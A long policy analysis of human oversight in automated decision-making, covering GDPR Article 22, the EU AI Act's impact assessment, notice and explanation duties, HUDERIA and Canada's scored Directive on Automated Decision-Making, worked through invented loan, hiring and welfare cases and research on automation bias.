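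So a single recruitment round can contain both kinds of decision, and unsuccessful candidates are the most likely to get the automated kind. For the supermarket applicant in 640th place, the decision that mattered was leaving him off the shortlist. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations that misidentify the decision are more likely to misjudge whether a person took part in it at the right point.

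These findings are limited because the employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and 30 organisations can't show how common the problem is across the country. But volunteers may well be more careful than average, which would make the result more worrying. The ICO also cites a background-checking company's survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

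The findings also mean that the official figure for automated decision-making is probably too low. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used it in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But the employers in the recruitment study also called their tools decision support, and the ICO thought that many were wrong. Businesses that misjudge their own staff's role will misreport their use of automated decision-making in a survey.

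The ICO lets employers either arrange meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the four safeguards. For a firm with thousands of applications, the second option may be cheaper and more honest.

### One loan refusal under both regimes

Suppose the bank runs its own scoring software, and the woman's score is low because her income fell while she was on parental leave. Her file contains payslips and a letter from her employer, and takes about five minutes to read. The table uses the criteria in the guidelines and cases to show how the classification of her refusal might change with the clerk's circumstances. The example is invented, and a court could disagree with some of the answers.

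| Time | Information | Authority | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clerk | None | None | Solely automated |
| Ten seconds | Full file | Free to overrule | Solely automated, because the clerk can't have considered the file |
| Ten minutes | Score only | Free to overrule | Probably solely automated, because the clerk has nothing to weigh against the score |
| Ten minutes | Full file | Can add a comment but not change the result | Solely automated |
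| Three minutes | Score, main factors and payslips | Can overrule with a manager's approval | Uncertain; depends on whether managers ever approve |
| Ten minutes | Full file and factors behind the score | Free to overrule without penalty | Human decision, if the clerk uses the time to assess the file |

If the bank is in the EU and the refusal is solely automated, the bank has to justify using automation at all. It would probably argue that automation was necessary for the loan contract. This would be difficult to show if the bank already employs clerks to handle these files, since they could have made the decision. The Commission's proposed amendment would remove that objection. If the bank's argument fails, the refusal is unlawful, even if the score was accurate. If it succeeds, the woman can demand an explanation, tell a person at the bank about her leave and have the refusal reconsidered.

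In the UK the bank could lawfully automate the refusal, provided it met the extra conditions for any sensitive data it used. It would have to send her information about the decision and tell her how to challenge it. A reviewer who saw the employer's letter could then correct the mistake. She would have much the same opportunity to challenge the refusal as in the EU, but she could not object to the automation itself.

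The woman needs none of these rights if the clerk with ten minutes reads the letter, applies the bank's policy of disregarding such dips in income and approves the loan. If the clerk overlooks the letter and refuses her, neither Article 22 nor the UK safeguards apply. She can still ask for a copy of her data or bring a discrimination claim, but she has no specific right to have someone review the refusal. If the bank had instead bought the score from an agency and almost always followed it, the SCHUFA ruling would let her, in the EU, treat the score itself as the automated decision and demand an explanation from the agency.

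Neither regime sets a minimum review time, but an inspector could compare the time clerks spend on each refusal with the time it takes to read a file. If reading takes five minutes and half the reviews last less than forty seconds, the bank will struggle to show that its clerks decided anything in those cases.

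## Whether human overseers can do what the rules ask

Suppose the bank gives its clerk ten minutes for each file, all the documents, the main factors behind the score, and the freedom to overrule the score without penalty. The clerk's decisions would probably count as human ones under the GDPR, and the clerk would have most of the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act. Applicants could still be no better off, because the clerk may overrule scores that were correct.

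### Green's argument from 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that estimate risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

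These rules all assume that people can recognise a bad output and improve on it. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this. Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the system raises no alert, and to follow wrong advice even when they have evidence against it. People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

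Green doubts that the "meaningful" standard solves this. Judges and many other officials already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm. Explanations meant to help them understand it can increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. Training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine.

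Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make bad systems look acceptable. Officials who believe a reviewer will catch errors have less reason to ask whether they should use the system at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

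This is a strong argument against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. The evidence therefore has little bearing on oversight by an analyst who looks at three months of refusals and notices that one district is doing badly.

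### What the person is there to do

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several of them. Clark, in a summary also called *Humans in the Loop*, explains four:

- In a corrective role, the person fixes mistakes, adapts general recommendations to a particular case or counteracts bias.
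- In a resilience role, the person takes over or shuts the system down in an emergency.
- In a justificatory role, the person gives reasons that make a decision more acceptable to those it affects.
- In a dignitary role, the person's presence protects the dignity of the affected person.

The other five roles include taking responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving a human job, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "warm body" role.

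These roles need different resources, and success means something different in each. The woman who wanted the car loan might reasonably want a person to hear her out, even if that person decides no more accurately than the software. Counting errors would not measure this benefit. But if the bank tells its regulator that the clerk is there to catch mistakes, a polite conversation with the applicant does not show that the clerk catches them.

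Policymakers often notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human who does it well, assuming that the two sets of strengths will add up. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the person may slow the machine down without improving its decisions, and the machine may leave the person too little time to think. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what the person is there to do, then regulate the person, the software and the workplace together. They draw examples of how to do this from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

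Overseers take a risk when they accept responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrows a term from car design, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the readings for another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running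 through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The bank's clerk could end up in a similar position if a newspaper reports that the bank has been refusing parents who took leave. Every refusal carries the clerk's name, but not the names of the people who chose the software and set the time limit. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons beyond the overseer's control, and that legal rules should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat.

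### Recruiters and bankers with a biased assistant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested oversight with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step online experiment.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a small loan, invested it in a project that tripled its value, and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics and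 were somewhat less accurate.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of them, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers also told them whether relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

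The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice.

People can reject much of what an AI system recommends and still absorb its bias, even after a warning. The AI changed whom these overseers favoured. Professionals working without AI tended to prefer women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

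The professionals' own preferences also mattered, about as much with an AI as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's view and showed no wish to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which most of them never see.

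The experiment put human oversight at a disadvantage because the professionals had the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI, so they could not contribute anything it had missed. A clerk who reads an employer's letter about parental leave has information that the score may not reflect. Only a few euros were at stake, and nobody had to explain a choice to a manager or an applicant. The experiment also took place online, although the EDPS describes it as a field experiment. The study is good evidence that experienced people don't automatically remove bias from an AI's recommendations, but much weaker evidence about how often clerks with a full file would miss a mistake.

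### Too much trust, and too little

In other experiments people trusted the machine too much. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations led them to choose worse treatments.

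A University of Washington laboratory experiment on hiring, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, also suggests that people adopt an AI's preferences. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudices. That is a useful reduction, but most of the bias remained.

The task may explain why radiologists followed bad advice while recruiters ignored good advice. In the JRC interviews, people were happy to let AI analyse data but doubted that it could judge softer qualities, such as how someone came across in a job interview. Overseers may defer to AI where they doubt their own judgment and interfere where they feel expert. If so, telling clerks to trust the score more, or less, won't be enough to fix a bank's review.

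In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), it found that people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them did better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also brought gains when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

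People may still decide better with AI than without it. Suppose a clerk alone gets 80% of cases right, the software alone 95%, and the two together 90%. The pair does worse than the software but much better than the clerk.

Most of this evidence also concerns older systems. The JRC's models were random forests, a long-established technique, and gave grades and weights. A bank clerk in 2026 might be checking a language model that can process the whole file and generate a fluent justification for its recommendation. Results from 2021 or 2023 don't show how often that clerk would spot a mistake. But better AI doesn't necessarily make review more useful.

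### When review reduces errors

If an AI gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer corrects 40% of those errors, 30 remain. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 49. At ten minutes per file, the bank pays for about 167 hours of review to reduce the number of errors by one.

Correct decisions in this example outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a small rate of false alarms cancels most of the benefit of review. The reviewer isn't careless or incompetent. Overturning 39 decisions at random would correct only about two errors and introduce 37.

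In general, let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When 5% of decisions are wrong, *c* has to be more than 19 times as large as *f*. In the example it is 20 times as large, just enough. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the arrangement. All the figures are invented, and some are rounded.

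| Arrangement, per 1,000 decisions | AI's errors | Corrected | Introduced | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Reviewer corrects 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| More suspicious reviewer corrects 60% but wrongly overturns 5% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| Worse AI, same reviewer | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
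| Better AI, same reviewer | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| Review of only 200 doubtful files, which contain 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 3 | 41 |

When the AI improves from 50 errors to 10, review goes from nearly useless to harmful, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct but can still overturn just as many correct decisions. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious also makes the overall results worse here, although it catches more errors. Reviewing only doubtful files works better than reviewing everything and takes a fifth of the time, provided the bank has some way to tell which files are doubtful.

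The rate at which reviewers override the AI is a poor measure of how well they oversee it. The original reviewer and one who chooses overrides at random both override 3.9% of decisions. Regulators have reason to suspect a reviewer who never disagrees with the AI's score, but a bank could satisfy them by encouraging more overrides and end up with worse decisions.

The totals also count every error as equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals. The 20 corrections go to people who should have had a loan, and the 19 new errors are loans to people who probably can't repay. The total falls by only one error, but much of the harm shifts from wrongly refused applicants to the bank and to borrowers with debts they can't afford. Someone who cares most about wrongful refusals could reasonably find that shift worthwhile. The bank would need to be open about it, since describing the arrangement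 as "the clerk catches mistakes" would be misleading.

A real bank would struggle to fill in the table because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can measure the clerk's performance only on cases where it already knows the right answer, such as test files with deliberate mistakes.

### Better conditions for overseers

In several replies to Green, researchers accept most of the evidence and try to improve the conditions in which overseers work. Sterz and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that the EDPS uses as its starting point, set four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the means to intervene, the information to understand and evaluate a decision, the agency to override it when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risk and to considering everyone the decision affects.

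The fourth condition adds most to the legal rules, which cover training and authority in detail but motives very little. A clerk whose bonus depends on files closed per hour may have the power and knowledge to correct a score but not want to take the time. The professionals in the JRC experiment could choose freely and see how the AI had reached its grades, but that wasn't enough. They were paid for picking good performers, whether or not they discriminated. This fits the view that intentions matter but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not compare people with different motives.

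To meet these conditions, the EDPS wants organisations to give overseers decent contracts, enough time and protection from reprisals. It also wants training to include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests this can reduce automation bias. Where time allows, overseers can record their own judgement before they see the system's output, an approach Green also calls promising.

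Airports use software called Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. It adds fictional dangerous items to X-ray images of luggage, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The bank could do the same with invented loan files, which would keep clerks attentive and provide some of the missing numbers for *c* and *f*.

The EDPS also recommends having a second person check important decisions. Whether that helps depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the example work independently. If both must agree to overturn a decision, they correct 8 errors and introduce almost none, which leaves about 42. If either can overturn it, they correct 32 but introduce 38, which leaves about 56. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and usually agrees, the bank pays twice for roughly the original result. The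 EDPS notes that reviewers are less likely to influence each other when they work in parallel without seeing each other's decisions.

The EDPS recommends that systems explain their decisions, but it also warns that explanations can create false confidence, as they did with the 220 clinicians. It cites a 2023 study suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. A bank would have to test its explanations on its own clerks, because an explanation that helps them with one kind of file might mislead them with another.

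The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues is more of a diagnostic tool. For monitoring to succeed, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available. The framework helps explain why the clerk in the example didn't correct 30 errors. If the employer's letter wasn't in the file, the bank needs a better document system. If the clerk saw the letter but didn't know that the bank disregards dips in income from parental leave, the bank needs better training. If the clerk knew this but the software rejected the change, training won't help.

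Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is a risk with any second reviewer. The template can therefore help people find weaknesses on paper. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether it led to fewer wrong decisions, although they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe.

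They acknowledge that some problems remain unsolved. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and those who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to check it. As evidence of this loss, they cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which found a risk of skills declining after exposure to AI. If loan clerks lose skills in the same way, *c* will fall over time, even if the bank measured it carefully in the first year.

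### Designing for overseers who fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who also worked on the 2026 framework, starts from the assumption that some overseers will be biased, careless or too close to the people they supervise. Democracies deal with this in politicians through elections, courts and a free press, and citizens can trust the government more because it doesn't depend on everyone in it being good. Laux wants to build the same kind of distrust into AI oversight. The EDPS lists six principles from a 2023 paper, which the bank might apply like this:

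- It justifies in a detailed report why it uses the scoring system and what it expects from it.
- It appoints overseers for limited periods, or rotates them.
- It gives important oversight decisions to several people.
- It keeps each overseer's or committee's powers narrow.
- It accepts that people can challenge its oversight in court.
- It publishes how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

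These principles protect against some problems that better training can't fix, such as a manager who discourages overrides. They also make it harder to blame a single clerk, because there is already a report with senior managers' names on it. But people from the same company may share prejudices, and the EDPS warns that this kind of design might not work where the organisation's own norms are biased. The JRC's interviewees put their employer's interests first, which is a reason to take this warning seriously. Laux accepts that the approach can't guarantee risk-free AI.

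Green's own proposal moves the question to an earlier stage. Before a government agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it. Some uses would be ruled out completely; Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

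| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or entirely automated | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to show that they work well together. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how people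 use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

Green and the other writers are closer than they first appear. Laux also wants a written justification, and the EDPS says that public evaluation and approval before use should complement human oversight. The main difference is who has to prove what. Under most existing rules, an agency may use the system if it provides oversight, and critics then have to show that the oversight fails. Green would assume that oversight is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise. Each proposal depends on a claim that evidence could support or undermine:

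| Proposal | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Overseers who meet all four conditions prevent more harm than those who lack one of them |
| EDPS | Its measures help overseers correct more errors without adding as many new ones |
| Gaube and colleagues | Organisations that use the template have fewer or less serious harms, as well as better records |
| Laux | Rotation, shared decisions and publicity expose failures that a single overseer would miss or hide |
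| Green | Trials predict how people perform in real use, and approving bodies do turn down systems that fail |

Green's proposal has weaknesses too. It is meant for public agencies, so for a private bank, a regulator would probably have to take the city council's role. Developers update AI models often, and a trial of one version may be little evidence of how its replacement will perform. Voters or councillors might also approve a popular system that treats a minority badly, which is one reason Green insists on fixed limits as well as a vote.

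The burden of proof should also apply to Green's default for doubtful cases, which is that people decide alone. Unaided people also make mistakes and discriminate, and Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials. A fair trial at the bank would therefore compare clerks alone, the software alone, and clerks reviewing the software on the same test files. It would count wrongful refusals separately from bad loans and break down the results by group.

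If a trial showed that the clerks removed 20 errors and added 19, the bank could improve the review, restrict it to doubtful files, or automate openly and spend its money on handling complaints. None of the 41 policies in Green's survey required anyone to run such a trial before putting a system into use.

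## How rights are protected through impact assessment, notice and remedy

The bank could use such a trial to measure how often its clerks make mistakes, but this wouldn't help an applicant whose file a clerk had already misread. An overseer works for the organisation, knows little beyond what is in the file, and can't correct a mistake without noticing it. The affected person might spot the mistake, but needs notice, reasons and somewhere to complain. Public services offer appeals because, as Tech Policy Press puts it, human decision-makers are "neither infallible nor always fair".

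Suppose a city welfare office in the EU starts using an AI system in 2028 that compares claimants' declared income with payroll records and recommends whether to continue, reduce or stop their housing benefit. One claimant cleans offices for two employers, one of whom pays him late, so he receives two months' wages in March. The system recommends stopping his benefit. The caseworker who reviews the recommendation has ten minutes, the full file and the authority to disagree, but she mistakes the late wages for a pay rise and stops the benefit.

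Because a human made this decision, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help the man it affects. Most of the AI Act's protections don't depend on whether a human made the decision, and the first of them applies before he has heard of the system.

### The assessment before first use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights, before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies and private bodies that provide public services. The Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services. Lenders that use AI to score creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also do an assessment. Freshfields, a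 law firm, notes that systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

So the welfare office must carry out an assessment, and so must the bank in the car loan example. The supermarket does not have to, although its CV-screening tool is also high-risk, but a city council that used the same tool to hire staff would.

The welfare office has to write down:

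- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups risk, given what the provider has disclosed
- how it will put human oversight into practice
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

In a good assessment, the office would identify people with irregular pay as a group at risk, explain how the system might misread late wages, and name someone who can restore a benefit quickly. But the office could fill in every heading without considering late wages, and the document would still look complete.

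The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI systems, on a template that the Commission's AI Office must supply. The office doesn't need the regulator's approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the system. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the provider has done, but it must update anything that has changed. If it has already done a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the new assessment supplements that one.

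Article 27 requires the office to describe its oversight, but not to provide evidence that it works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that deployers should continuously and rigorously assess whether oversight works.

### What the public can look up

The claimant has no right under Article 27 to read the full assessment, but he may be able to find a summary of its findings in an EU database. Under Article 49, the provider must register the system there before selling it, and a public authority must register its own use and include the summary in its entry. The welfare office may not use a system that the provider hasn't registered.

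A bank, as a private company, doesn't have to register its use of a scoring system. Its regulator receives the impact assessment, but someone applying for a car loan can't look up even a summary of it.

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. They also supply less information, omitting the summary of the rights assessment among other items. Secrecy may be justified where publishing details would help suspects evade detection. It is harder to justify for a tool that helps assess asylum claims, because an applicant's lawyer can't use the database to find out whether the authority has such a tool or what risks the authority identified.

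### Notice and reasons

Few claimants will search an EU database, so notice matters more. Article 26 requires the welfare office to tell the man that he is subject to the system. A recital adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention his right to an explanation. The article doesn't specify when the office must tell him. A sentence on the claim form he signed two years ago might comply, but he would be much more likely to act on one in the letter stopping his benefit.

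He can then ask the office for an explanation under Article 86, which applies if:

- the office based its decision on the output of a listed high-risk system (critical infrastructure is again an exception)
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on him
- he considers that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person affected doesn't have to prove that the decision harmed him to get an explanation. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated either, so his request doesn't fail because a caseworker spent ten minutes on the case. The office could still argue that the caseworker relied on the payroll records and not on the AI system's recommendation, and a court may eventually have to decide what it means to base a decision on a system's output.

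The office must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. For example, it could explain that the system recommended stopping his benefit because his recorded income doubled in March, and that the caseworker agreed. He would then see the mistake and could contest it by sending his payslips, which he couldn't do if the office told him only that the system "supports staff in assessing eligibility".

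EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so a person affected by a solely automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, so if national law gives the person four weeks to appeal, they should appeal first and add the explanation later.

### Where the claimant can complain

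An explanation of a benefits decision doesn't return the claimant's money. The most direct way to get it back is an ordinary appeal under national benefits law, first to the benefits office and then usually to a court or tribunal. The AI Act doesn't change that route, so the claimant's chances depend heavily on how well the country's appeals already work.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, including a tenants' association that isn't itself affected. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't oblige it to decide a claimant's case or restore his benefit. A benefits office's failure to tell him about the AI system would be a breach, but a caseworker's honest misreading probably wouldn't.

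Article 77 of the EU AI Act is useful when the same mistake affects many people. It gives powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and each member state must publish a list of the bodies it has chosen. These bodies can obtain documents that the Act requires, in a form they can understand, when they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system.

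Suppose most people in the city with two cleaning jobs are migrants. The equality body could ask for the office's assessment, find no mention of irregular pay, and have the system tested on invented claimants who differ only in when their wages arrive. The cleaner couldn't do this himself or compel the equality body to take up the matter, and a body with few technical staff may struggle to interpret what it receives.

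### HUDERIA

Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain but gives little guidance on how to do one. HUDERIA, the method that the Council of Europe offers alongside its AI treaty, concentrates on the process. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has four parts.

1. In the context-based risk analysis, the team looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and planned use, and decides whether a fuller assessment is needed.
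2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team works out whom the system may affect and consults them.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, the team judges how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, how far anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. In the mitigation plan, the team sets out how it will prevent or reduce the harms, and how affected people can obtain a remedy.

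The team repeats the work as the system or its surroundings change.

The question about reversibility would be valuable in the cleaner's case. A welfare official might regard a wrongly stopped benefit as easy to reverse, because the office can pay the arrears. A tenant would point out that he could lose his home in the meantime. The AI Act relies less on consulting affected people. Its recital on assessments suggests that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't mention involving them.

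HUDERIA doesn't prescribe what a team must do in response to a particular assessment result. Two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same system, and both could go ahead with it.

### Canada's scored levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, links the result of an impact assessment to specific duties. It applies to federal departments, not private businesses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers even systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Departments therefore can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

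Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department currently answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what it is doing to manage the risk, worth up to 77. Of the risk points, up to 55 come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about effects on people and the environment. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final version.

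If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Who may decide | Explanation | Outside review | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system alone | General account published online | None | Assistant deputy minister |
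| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system alone | As Level I, plus individual reasons with each refusal | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human must make the final decision | As Level II | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human must make the final decision | As Level II | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

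The review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The columns on explanation and approval follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of the 2025 amendments. The rule on who may decide is the same in that draft and in the Secretariat's 2023 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

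The draft also describes the human's role in more detail. At Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At Levels III and IV, they review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness", and staff need recurring training that covers how the system works. Neither version sets a minimum time for the review.

A few points can change a system's level. Suppose a federal benefits system has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make every final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of the maximum, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II and may refuse people benefits by itself.

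That may be reasonable for a well-tested system. But the mitigation points are for measures such as data quality, audit trails, privacy and consultation, and a good privacy plan doesn't justify removing the human from a decision about someone's rent.

Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department with full marks for everything else would get the deduction without earning any points for consultation. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, a department that has barely studied its system can therefore end up at a lower level than one that has looked hard for problems.

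Even so, Canada's approach has two advantages for someone like the cleaner. At Level II and above, a refusal letter should already give the reasons, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it, whereas under Article 86 he has to ask for them. An outsider can also check whether the department did what the system's impact level requires. HUDERIA and Article 27 leave more to judgement, which is better for unusual risks but makes it harder to prove that an assessment was poor.

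### How good the assessments are

There is little research on the quality of impact assessments, partly because few organisations have had to carry out those required by the EU yet. In December 2025 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many people in the high-risk AI field don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, the study drew on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviewees worked on AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

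Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common the problem is. They also took place in 2024, when the AI Act was being adopted and people were unsure what it would require, as van der Have (2025) notes in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*. Some organisations have probably improved since. The finding is still worrying because Article 27 relies on deployers to assess themselves, and a welfare office that doesn't know how to look for a risk is unlikely to report it.

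Canada has had mandatory assessments for longer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reports that stakeholders consulted for the directive's third review asked for assessments that were better and easier to find, and for a study of whether the existing requirements worked. Participants in a second round complained that departments were inconsistent about whom they consulted when preparing assessments.

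In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk, which affects how staff process them. They compared its published impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body, with applicants' own accounts in Reddit discussions.

The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts. The applicants, however, didn't understand how the decisions were made, and compared cases with each other to work out the criteria. Their experience also depended on where they came from, although the documents described a uniform procedure. Das and colleagues found that the assessment didn't adequately capture the harm from waiting and uncertainty.

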